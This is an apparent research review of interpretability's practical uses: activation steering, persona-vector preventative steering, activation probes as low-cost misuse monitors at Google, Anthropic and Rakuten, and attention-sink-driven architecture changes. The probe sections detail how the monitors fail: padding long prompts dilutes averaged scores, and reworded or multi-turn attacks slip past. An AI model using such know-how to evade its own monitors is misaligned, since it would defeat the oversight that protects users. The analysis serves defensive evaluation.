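In 2026, two researchers at Nokia Bell Labs narrowed the gap by studying what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that an instruction changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. Their method sets the strength separately for each token:

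h_new = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v

The middle term works like a probe. It sets the steering strength based on the current activations, so it could leave "We walked across" unchanged and steer only after "the". Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered activations resemble those the prompt produces. The best version does this at every layer.

The method beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. The lead is much smaller on the 9B model, which is better at following instructions, so the lead might disappear on far larger commercial models. On the 2B model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

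AxBench doesn't measure whether steering damages a model's other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to attack, and compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models. No steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. Steering can still be useful to a developer who wants a very strong effect and will accept some damage, because its strength is adjustable.

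### Steering during training

A more promising use of steering is to prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait. It relies on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, and software can find them using only a plain-language description of the trait. As Heyman and Vandeputte describe the procedure, a language model writes five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions. The target model answers each question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers of each kind. A judge discards answers that don't follow their instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

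Developers can reduce a trait such as sycophancy by subtracting its vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose fine-tuning on flattering answers would normally shift the model 3 units towards sycophancy. If steering supplies 2 of them, training only has to build 1 into the weights, so the model is left with a shift of 1 unit when the steering stops. Because the steering is used only during training, the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

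Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this independently on three open models. Fine-tuning the models on data that displayed either sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait scores when they repeated the training with the strongest steering they tried, and the range of MMLU scores across all steering strengths.

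| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

In Llama, preventative steering worked well against sycophancy but hardly reduced hallucination. For any one model and trait, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points, and the answers stayed coherent.

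The steering also unintentionally changed how the models handled harmful requests. Training on the hallucination data made them much easier to attack, and steering reversed most of this. On one standard set of attacks, the success rate fell from 61% to 22% for Llama, from 72% to 4% for the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% for the larger one. With sycophancy, the effects were mostly smaller and inconsistent. The larger Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe requests on another test, up from 42%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed all of these changes. Each result comes from a single training run.

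Preventative steering also has an easy alternative, inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. But according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the model may still show the trait when something in the context triggers it, and inoculating against one trait can affect others. In one experiment, a prompt meant to stop a model from learning to write in Spanish also affected how much it learned to write in capitals.

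### Tasks where steering does better than an instruction

An instruction is usually better than steering for a topic or style that a developer can name. It takes little effort to write, works on models whose weights the developer can't see, and can be reused with the next model. The evidence for steering is stronger for general dispositions. Xenos and colleagues compared their steering method with a short instruction on three open models of 8 or 9 billion weights. Prompting scored higher on AxBench's concepts, but steering scored higher on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. The table gives the scores for two of the models, out of 100.

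| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | Gemma 2 9B, prompted | Gemma 2 9B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers | 58.7 | 80.3 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 75.2 | 83.1 | 70.4 | 82.4 |

Gemma scored 79.5 on truthfulness with no intervention, so the instruction lowered its score. This suggests that steering's advantage came as much from a poor prompt as from a good method. The researchers tuned the steering separately for each concept but used simple instructions along the lines of "focus on incorporating" the concept. Before adopting steering, a developer would want to see it compared with a carefully written prompt.

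Steering may also hold up better than prompting in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and on the chosen concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with steering. Steering applies to every token, whereas the system prompt gets further away as the conversation grows. But the test covered only five concepts, and a developer could repeat the instruction every few turns.

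Steering can also reinforce an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested requests for particular formats, such as a set number of sections. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting alone succeeded 85.7% of the time, and adding single-layer steering raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, adding steering raised success from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. Software can check most formats, though, so a developer could instead ask again whenever an answer fails. If failures were independent, one retry would raise Gemma's success rate from 85.7% to about 98%, and the model would generate 14% more answers on average. Steering would therefore be more valuable for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone.

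## Probes as low-cost monitors in deployed products

In commercial products, reading a model's activations is more common than changing them. Google and Anthropic say they use probes to spot people trying to misuse their models, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses probes to catch personal data. In each case, the alternative is a second model that reads the same text.

### What a check costs

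A probe adds little computation to running a model, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. They estimate that running the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, or two for each weight.

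Suppose a company handles a million requests of 1,000 tokens each, using chips that cost $2 an hour and perform 400 trillion useful operations per second. The separate classifier then needs

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 8 billion = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

That takes about 5.6 chip-hours, or $11. The same calculation gives the other costs.

| Task | Operations per token | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
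| Answering the requests with the 27-billion-weight model | 54 billion | $75 |
| Checking them with a classifier of the same size | 54 billion | $75 |
| Checking them with the 4-billion-weight classifier | 8 billion | $11 |
| Checking them with a probe | 377,000 | $0.0005 |

Actual costs would be higher, because chips run well below this speed when generating text one token at a time. But the small classifier would still need about 21,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe.

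Companies usually combine a probe with a classifier. The probe checks every request and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. If it passes on 5.5% of all requests, as Anthropic's does, a small classifier costs about $0.61 per million requests instead of $11. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the classifier, so a better probe saves money mainly by passing on fewer harmless requests.

Unlike a text classifier, a probe works only on the activations of the model it was trained on, so the company needs a new probe for every new model.

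### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because legitimate security work often looks like an attack. The probes use activations from a single layer, and only from the user's side of the conversation. For comparison, the researchers instructed Gemini models to classify the same prompts. The table compares Flash as a classifier with a simple linear probe and the more elaborate probe that the researchers selected for further tests.

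| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |

On short prompts, the selected probe missed the same share of attacks as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its weakness is the 0.7% of ordinary requests that it wrongly flagged. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million requests, the probe would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. A company that blocked every flagged request would annoy a lot of customers. (Flash would do better but would still raise about 3,000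 false alarms.)

The researchers therefore set two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one go through, requests that score above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash classifies those in between. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

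Flash may not be the strongest baseline. The team tried eight other instructions without finding a better one, but it didn't fine-tune a small language model for the task, which might have been cheaper and more accurate than Flash.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The claim of success is Google's own, and the paper gives no error rates from live use.

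### Long inputs and other unfamiliar data

The linear probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +4, and the user attaches 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −2. The average is

(100 × 4 − 900,000 × 2) / 900,100 ≈ −2.0

When a probe averages its scores over a long prompt, a harmful request has practically no effect on the result. Using the highest score instead would catch the request, but a long prompt also gives harmless text many more chances to score highly by accident. One version that used the highest value of a moving average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, and another flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

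Google's selected probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training an older design on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. That might still be a small expense for a company of Google's size, but it would slow down the search for better designs.

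Even with better averaging, the selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. Only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were of this kind. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded to avoid detection, compared with 21% for Flash. The probe did better on a collection of previously known evasion methods, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. Google's results suggest that this depends on whether the attack resembles something the probe has learned to recognise.

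### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's system screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used separate language models to check the user's prompts and the model's answers. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

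In the new version, a linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe is useful at this second stage because it tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat the safeguards, the probe alone did almost as well as the fine-tuned Haiku model, a stronger baseline than a model given only a written instruction. The two combined did better than either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

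Cunningham and colleagues also tested intermediate versions between the old system and the new one, which helps show how much of the improvement came from the probe.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
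| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

The paper's main reported saving in compute is 40-fold, from the second row to the last. Running two classifiers in sequence, using newer models and improving the engineering together reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the small classifier with a probe reduced it by another factor of eight, and this second reduction is the one attributable to interpretability.

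Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The probe did not cause this drop. The version without a probe refused only 0.036% of requests, so the improvement came from the earlier changes.

The evidence that the probe made the system harder to defeat is weak. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous system's rate they would have found about 1.7. Human testers may also miss many weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that its automated testing system matched or beat the best human attempt in every comparison, across three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons.

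The figures for refusals and cost come from what the paper calls a "shadow deployment" in December 2025. The term normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it, but Anthropic's announcement calls it a month of deployment. Later accounts describe live use. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced new probes for detecting cyber misuse of Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that blocking suspicious traffic would hinder some legitimate security work. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and sends flagged conversations to a language model. Anthropic says Opus 5's safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5 with one change, so Fable 5 probably has the same design.

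### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages to its AI agents before other software processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which has authors from both companies, describes a system for doing this. For privacy reasons, the researchers had to train it on invented messages, although it needed to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

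The probes use activations from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the customer. It processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens, which also avoids the problem with long inputs. Getting the activations therefore takes extra computation, which it doesn't at Google and Anthropic. The system saves money because the second model is small and doesn't have to write an answer.

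Goodfire built a probe to find personal data by training an SAE on Llama's activations and feeding its features into a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The probe had an F1 score of 96%, a measure that is high only if a system finds most of the personal data and raises few false alarms. The same Llama model scored 51% when the researchers prompted it to find the data. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as the probe but cost roughly 10 and 500 times as much.

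However, DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama, did at least as well when the researchers fine-tuned it as a classifier for the same task. It found as much of the personal data as the SAE probe when they counted only exact matches, and more when they also counted partial matches. The fine-tuned model looks like the better choice for this one task.

Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is sometimes better, but argues that a company can add more probes to the same Llama model at almost no extra cost. If running Llama costs 20 times as much as running a small fine-tuned classifier, the probes become cheaper once the company needs more than 20 classifiers. A business with many compliance rules might need that many, but the Rakuten project covered only four types of personal data.

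Goodfire says Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and calls this the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. Goodfire has an interest in the claim, though Rakuten employees also put their names to it. The published error rates come from tests run on real messages before deployment.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that the SAE helped, because most earlier comparisons had found that SAEs did not. The best known is from March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, with disguises that had not appeared in training, and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

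On unfamiliar prompts, the simple linear probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers had expected the SAE to help on these prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations. But no single SAE feature could separate even the training examples properly. Probes that combined about 20 features learned the training examples but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

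Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The researchers added that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help much. These results and similar ones from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

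SAEs may be better suited to detecting personal data than harmful intent. A phone number is concrete and takes up a few tokens, while harmful intent can depend on the whole request. Smith and colleagues noted that SAEs' few successes tended to involve fairly simple concepts. There was also more room for improvement at Rakuten, because ordinary probes trained on invented messages lost much of their accuracy on real ones. The probes had probably learned quirks of the invented messages, and the SAE, which had learned its features from ordinary web text, may have filtered some of these out.

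Goodfire suggests other reasons, including its smaller dictionary and the large amount of Japanese text, a language that Llama doesn't officially support. In separate tests, SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on Japanese but not on English. But the Japanese test also used a different SAE and version of Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the advantage may not carry over to other customers. The notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

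SAEs can also help developers check a probe's training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this imbalance before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws about as well.

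### Whether a probe counts as understanding

Probes can be seen as ordinary machine learning applied to an unusual input, a model's activations. A probe is trained on labelled examples and outputs a number, but it doesn't explain why a request is dangerous or how the model recognised it. Google's selected probe passes the activations through a small neural network, so it isn't a single direction that someone could study. The researchers chose it as the best of 100 training runs. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced another probe that did about as well after trying about 2,500 designs.

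Researchers first had to discover that a model's internal activations were a useful input for monitoring. Linear probes began as a way to find out what information each layer of a network contains, and they work as monitors that need little compute only because models represent many concepts in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. Anthropic describes its probes as building on its interpretability research. The Rakuten project shows the practical value of reading activations, since the same Llama model contained information about personal data that prompting couldn't elicit.

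It is therefore reasonable to count the savings from probes as a benefit of interpretability research, though mostly of its simplest and cheapest part. A company can use a probe without knowing what any neuron does or how the model reaches an answer. The systems that Google and Anthropic describe don't use SAEs either, so their success provides little evidence about whether the much larger investment in SAEs will prove worthwhile.

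## Attention sinks and the search for faster, cheaper models

Probes save money by replacing a second model, but research into a model's internals can also make the model itself cheaper to run. The best-documented example is the attention sink, in which language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers explained this pattern in 2023 while trying to fix a fault, and developers have since designed new models to accommodate or remove it.

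### Why models attend to the first token

The attention part of a layer consists of many units called heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

score: aⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

weight: sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

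output = Σⱼ sⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query. The second step, softmax, makes the weights add up to exactly 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token contains anything relevant.

Suppose three tokens are all irrelevant and score 0. Each gets a weight of one third, so the head mixes three useless values into its output. If a first token with a score of 4 is added, it gets 54.6 / 57.6, or 95% of the attention, because exp(4) is about 54.6. The other three get 1.7% each. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output, which is best when it has nothing to contribute.

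Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They argue that early tokens easily become sinks during training because nearly all later tokens can attend to them. In Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer after the first two attended heavily to the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, so the first token's meaning hardly matters.

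Later research supports the softmax explanation. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts Gu and colleagues' finding that sinks don't form when researchers replace softmax with an operation whose weights needn't add up to 1. Sinks may also be useful to the model, since Barbero and colleagues argue that they stop deep models from mixing tokens together so much that the differences between them blur.

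### StreamingLLM

While a model generates text, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache grows with the text and eventually fills the chip's memory. An obvious remedy is a sliding window, which keeps only the entries for the most recent tokens.

Xiao and colleagues found that this remedy could make a model's predictions far worse. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. When Llama-2-13B processed a long book with a window of the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered the perplexity to 5.40.

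In the toy example, deleting the first token reduces the sum in the softmax from 57.6 to 3, which raises the weight of each irrelevant token from 1.7% to 33%. Heads that had contributed almost nothing then add noise to every layer. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the model needed something in those positions but not the original words. The damage varied between models. Losing the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

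The researchers' method, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens along with a window of recent ones. It also renumbers the tokens in the cache so that their positions never exceed those used in training. The method requires no retraining, and perplexity stayed stable over texts of four million tokens.

StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only earlier method with acceptable quality, which recomputed the whole window for every new token. Both methods used about the same memory. StreamingLLM has no such speed advantage over an ordinary sliding window, but an ordinary window can produce nonsense.

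StreamingLLM could let a chatbot run all day without breaking down, but it doesn't give the model a longer memory. By the afternoon, the chatbot would have lost everything from the morning except the first four tokens. When the researchers tested recall, they asked only about information from 20 lines earlier. Companies still adopted the method quickly. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to its software in October 2023, Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024.

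### Building the sink into the model

If a model needs somewhere to put unused attention, developers can provide it during training. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a special sink token at the start of every text. It then needed only that one token to stay stable, whereas an ordinary model needed several. They also tested Evan Miller's proposal to add 1 to the sum in the softmax so that the weights can total less than 1. That change helped less, and the model still used its early tokens as sinks.

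OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, replace Miller's fixed 1 with a number that each head learns:

sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(aᵢ))

If b is 4 and three irrelevant tokens score 0, their weights add up to only 5%, and the remaining 95% goes to no token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this lets a head ignore every token, but it doesn't report how much the change improved the models.

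Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which five of every six layers attend to only the latest 128 tokens, to save memory. Once a text is longer than that, heads in those layers can't use the first token as a sink. The report gives measurements comparing three designs on a test model with 32 billion weights.

| Design | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
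| Every layer sees the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 9.5 |
| Short windows, no sink term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Short windows with a learned sink term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 10.3 |

The short windows shrink the KV cache nearly sixfold on long texts, and the sink term prevents the loss of quality they would otherwise cause. This is the clearest evidence that knowledge of sinks helps developers build cheaper models. Xiaomi warns that the results may depend on its model size and data, and it didn't publish long-text scores for the version without the sink term.

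The learned term doesn't remove sinks completely. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) found that gpt-oss still attends heavily to the first token in its middle layers. It suggests this happens because a real token, unlike the learned term, has a value that the model can use to add a fixed adjustment to its activations.

### Gated attention

A different solution lets the model turn down a head's output after the attention step. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's activations x:

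gated output = output × σ(x · W)

The sigmoid σ is the function probes use, and training sets the weights W. If a head's output is (2, −4) and its gate is 0.1, the head contributes only (0.2, −0.4), whichever tokens it attended to.

The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 designs. The table shows four of them, each trained on 400 billion tokens. All are mixture-of-experts models with about 15 billion weights.

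| Change to the model | Added weights | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| A gate for each number in a head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8 |

Adding one gate per head improved the model far more than adding extra experts with 250 times as many weights. The gates added less than 2% to the running time. They also made training more stable. With a high learning rate, which adjusts the weights in larger steps, a deep model without gates failed to train, while the gated version improved slightly.

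The most detailed gates reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. But removing the sink explains little of the improvement in perplexity. When all the heads shared the same gates, the first token still received 30% of the attention, yet the model achieved about 85% of the full improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the gate's position between two linear steps in the attention calculation. The gate allows the layer to compute more complicated functions, because without it the two steps amount to one.

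Sinks may matter more for long texts. On RULER, a test of long-text ability, models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens. When the researchers extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the extension, but they don't have a rigorous explanation.

### Which models use these designs

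Gated attention is now common among open models. Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 use it in one of every four layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The gallery also lists it in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4, Poolside's Laguna models and two Meta models from August and October 2026. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar gate in another large model.

Learned sink terms are less common. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, released in April 2026, extends the design of MiMo-V2-Flash, and Raschka lists learned sinks in a coding model that Recursive released in October. The designs of the leading closed models are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use either.

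### Outlier activations and 8-bit inference

Models usually store each number in 16 bits. Storing it in 8 halves the memory, but 8 bits allow only 256 different values. If the activations in a list range from −1 to 1, the software can space these values about 0.008 apart. If one activation is 60, the software has to space the values about 0.47 apart, and most of the other activations round to zero.

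In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that such outliers become a serious problem in models with around 6.7 billion weights or more. The outliers occur in only a few positions in the list of activations, so their method, LLM.int8(), handles those positions in 16 bits and the rest, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8. It halved the memory needed to run models with up to 175 billion weights, with no measurable loss of quality.

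Developers have since moved to smaller formats and often prepare the model for them during training. OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss with most of its weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model, which has 117 billion weights, can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the learned sink term made this easier, but OpenAI hasn't published a test of that.

The connection is plausible because sinks and very large activations often occur together. In Llama-2, the first token's activations become much larger in the layer where the sink appears, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* takes this as evidence that the large activations trigger the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces very large activations to a single layer. But Qiu and colleagues found that gating only the values reduced the average peak activation from 1,053 to 125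 while leaving 30% of attention on the first token, so a model can have a sink without such extreme activations. Gating the output instead reduced the peak to 94 and nearly eliminated the sink, so it may also help with low-precision formats.

### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

In a defence of interpretability, Potts credits induction heads with helping to improve state space models. These models compress the earlier text into a fixed amount of memory instead of keeping a key and value for every token. Long texts therefore take less memory and computation to process, but the model may lose a detail needed later.

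An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the head makes "Potter" more likely. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues turned this ability into a test in 2022. A model reads a string of random tokens that contains a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. They added a second test, associative recall, in which the model must give the value paired with a given key.

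Existing state space models did poorly on these tests, so the researchers designed H3 to remember tokens and compare them. On ordinary web text, H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity. A hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point, and hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

Newer designs such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet have replaced H3, but the hybrid approach has spread. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 17 of 27 model releases from 2026 as hybrids of different memory mechanisms, compared with none of six from 2022 and 2023. All 11 high-performing open models compared in the paper can still look up individual earlier tokens, the ability that Fu and colleagues' tests measure.

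Using fewer attention layers can save a lot of memory. By Raschka's figures, IBM's Granite 4.1, with 30 billion weights and attention in all 64 layers, needs 256 kibibytes of cache per token. A larger NVIDIA model, with 120 billion weights but only eight attention layers, needs 8 kibibytes. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 26 gigabytes compared with 0.8 gigabytes.

### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

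Most attention heads don't need the whole text. In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of heads in the models they studied do most of the copying of facts from a long text, and that disabling these retrieval heads makes a model invent answers. Later that year, Guangxuan Xiao, the lead researcher on StreamingLLM, and colleagues used the distinction between retrieval heads and the rest to shrink the cache.

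Their method, DuoAttention, gives each head a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix between attention over the full text and attention over only the sinks and recent tokens. Tan and colleagues explain that training adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the original model's. The software then rounds each number, so some heads keep the full cache and the rest keep only the sinks and recent tokens.

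DuoAttention reduced memory use by up to 2.55 times in older models and up to 1.67 times in newer ones, where several heads already share keys and values. This difference is typical of efficiency research, because each improvement leaves less waste for the next to remove.

Two successors from 2026 extend the idea. HydraHead converts the less important heads to a fixed-size memory, and Elastic Attention chooses for each input which heads attend to the full text. In most hybrid models, however, developers now decide before training which layers will attend to the full text, so they don't have to examine the heads afterwards. Other models learn which tokens to attend to. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, a small component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for some of the layers.

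### How much credit interpretability deserves

The five advances began in different ways.

| Advance | Starting point | What the internals revealed |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | A sliding window that failed | Why it failed and which tokens to keep |
| 8-bit inference | Large models that lost accuracy in 8 bits | Which activations caused the loss |
| Gated attention | Gains from gates that nobody had explained | Why gates might help, once the gains were known |
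| H3 | Induction heads | An ability that a replacement for attention needs |
| DuoAttention | Retrieval heads and sinks | Which heads need the whole text |

Only H3 and DuoAttention began with a study of model internals. But H3 also drew partly on ordinary engineering, since researchers had used associative recall as a test long before anyone described induction heads.

StreamingLLM began in 2023, when Xiao, an intern at Meta, was assigned to make a model handle longer conversations than it was trained for. Xiao looked at the attention patterns only after the sliding window had failed. Researchers had noticed in 2019 that heads in BERT attend to punctuation and separator tokens when the heads' usual function doesn't apply to the input, but four years passed before someone with a practical problem used that observation.

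Interpretability still deserves a good deal of the credit for StreamingLLM. An engineer might have found the fix by trial and error, but would have had little reason to try keeping four meaningless tokens. The explanation also suggested further designs, including the sink token. The analysis also took little compute, since the attention maps in the paper average over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each.

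The case for crediting interpretability with gated attention is weaker. Qiu and colleagues noticed that a more complicated design, which used gates to choose between experts, kept most of its advantage even with only one expert to choose. They then found the best place for the gate by training many versions. A team that never looked at an attention map could have done the same. However, Bondarenko and colleagues had arrived at a similar gate in 2023 by studying attention heads that learn to do nothing, while trying to remove outliers from smaller models. Knowledge of the internals could therefore have led developers to gating sooner.

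Credit is also hard to assign because developers don't always explain what a change achieved. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of 40 technical reports on open models, notes that the OLMo 2 report cites the source of each architectural change and shows its effect. MIT HAN Lab writes that OpenAI explicitly attributes its sink term to StreamingLLM, but in its model card OpenAI only calls the term similar to two earlier ideas, Miller's and attention sinks.

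All these gains are modest compared with those from more data and computing power. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on a model with 1.7 billion weights, adding gates raised the MMLU score from 50.2 to 51.2, while training the ungated model on almost nine times as much data raised it to 59.1. A rough interpolation suggests that the gates were worth about 15–25% more training data. Gates cost little to add, and they could save more than $10 million on a $100 million training run.

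In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic improvements had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months since 2012, but that growth in computing power had contributed even more to progress. Ideas from interpretability account for only some of the algorithmic improvements. Faster hardware can also match many of the savings without requiring any understanding of how a model works internally. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about three times as many 16-bit operations per second as its predecessor, the A100.

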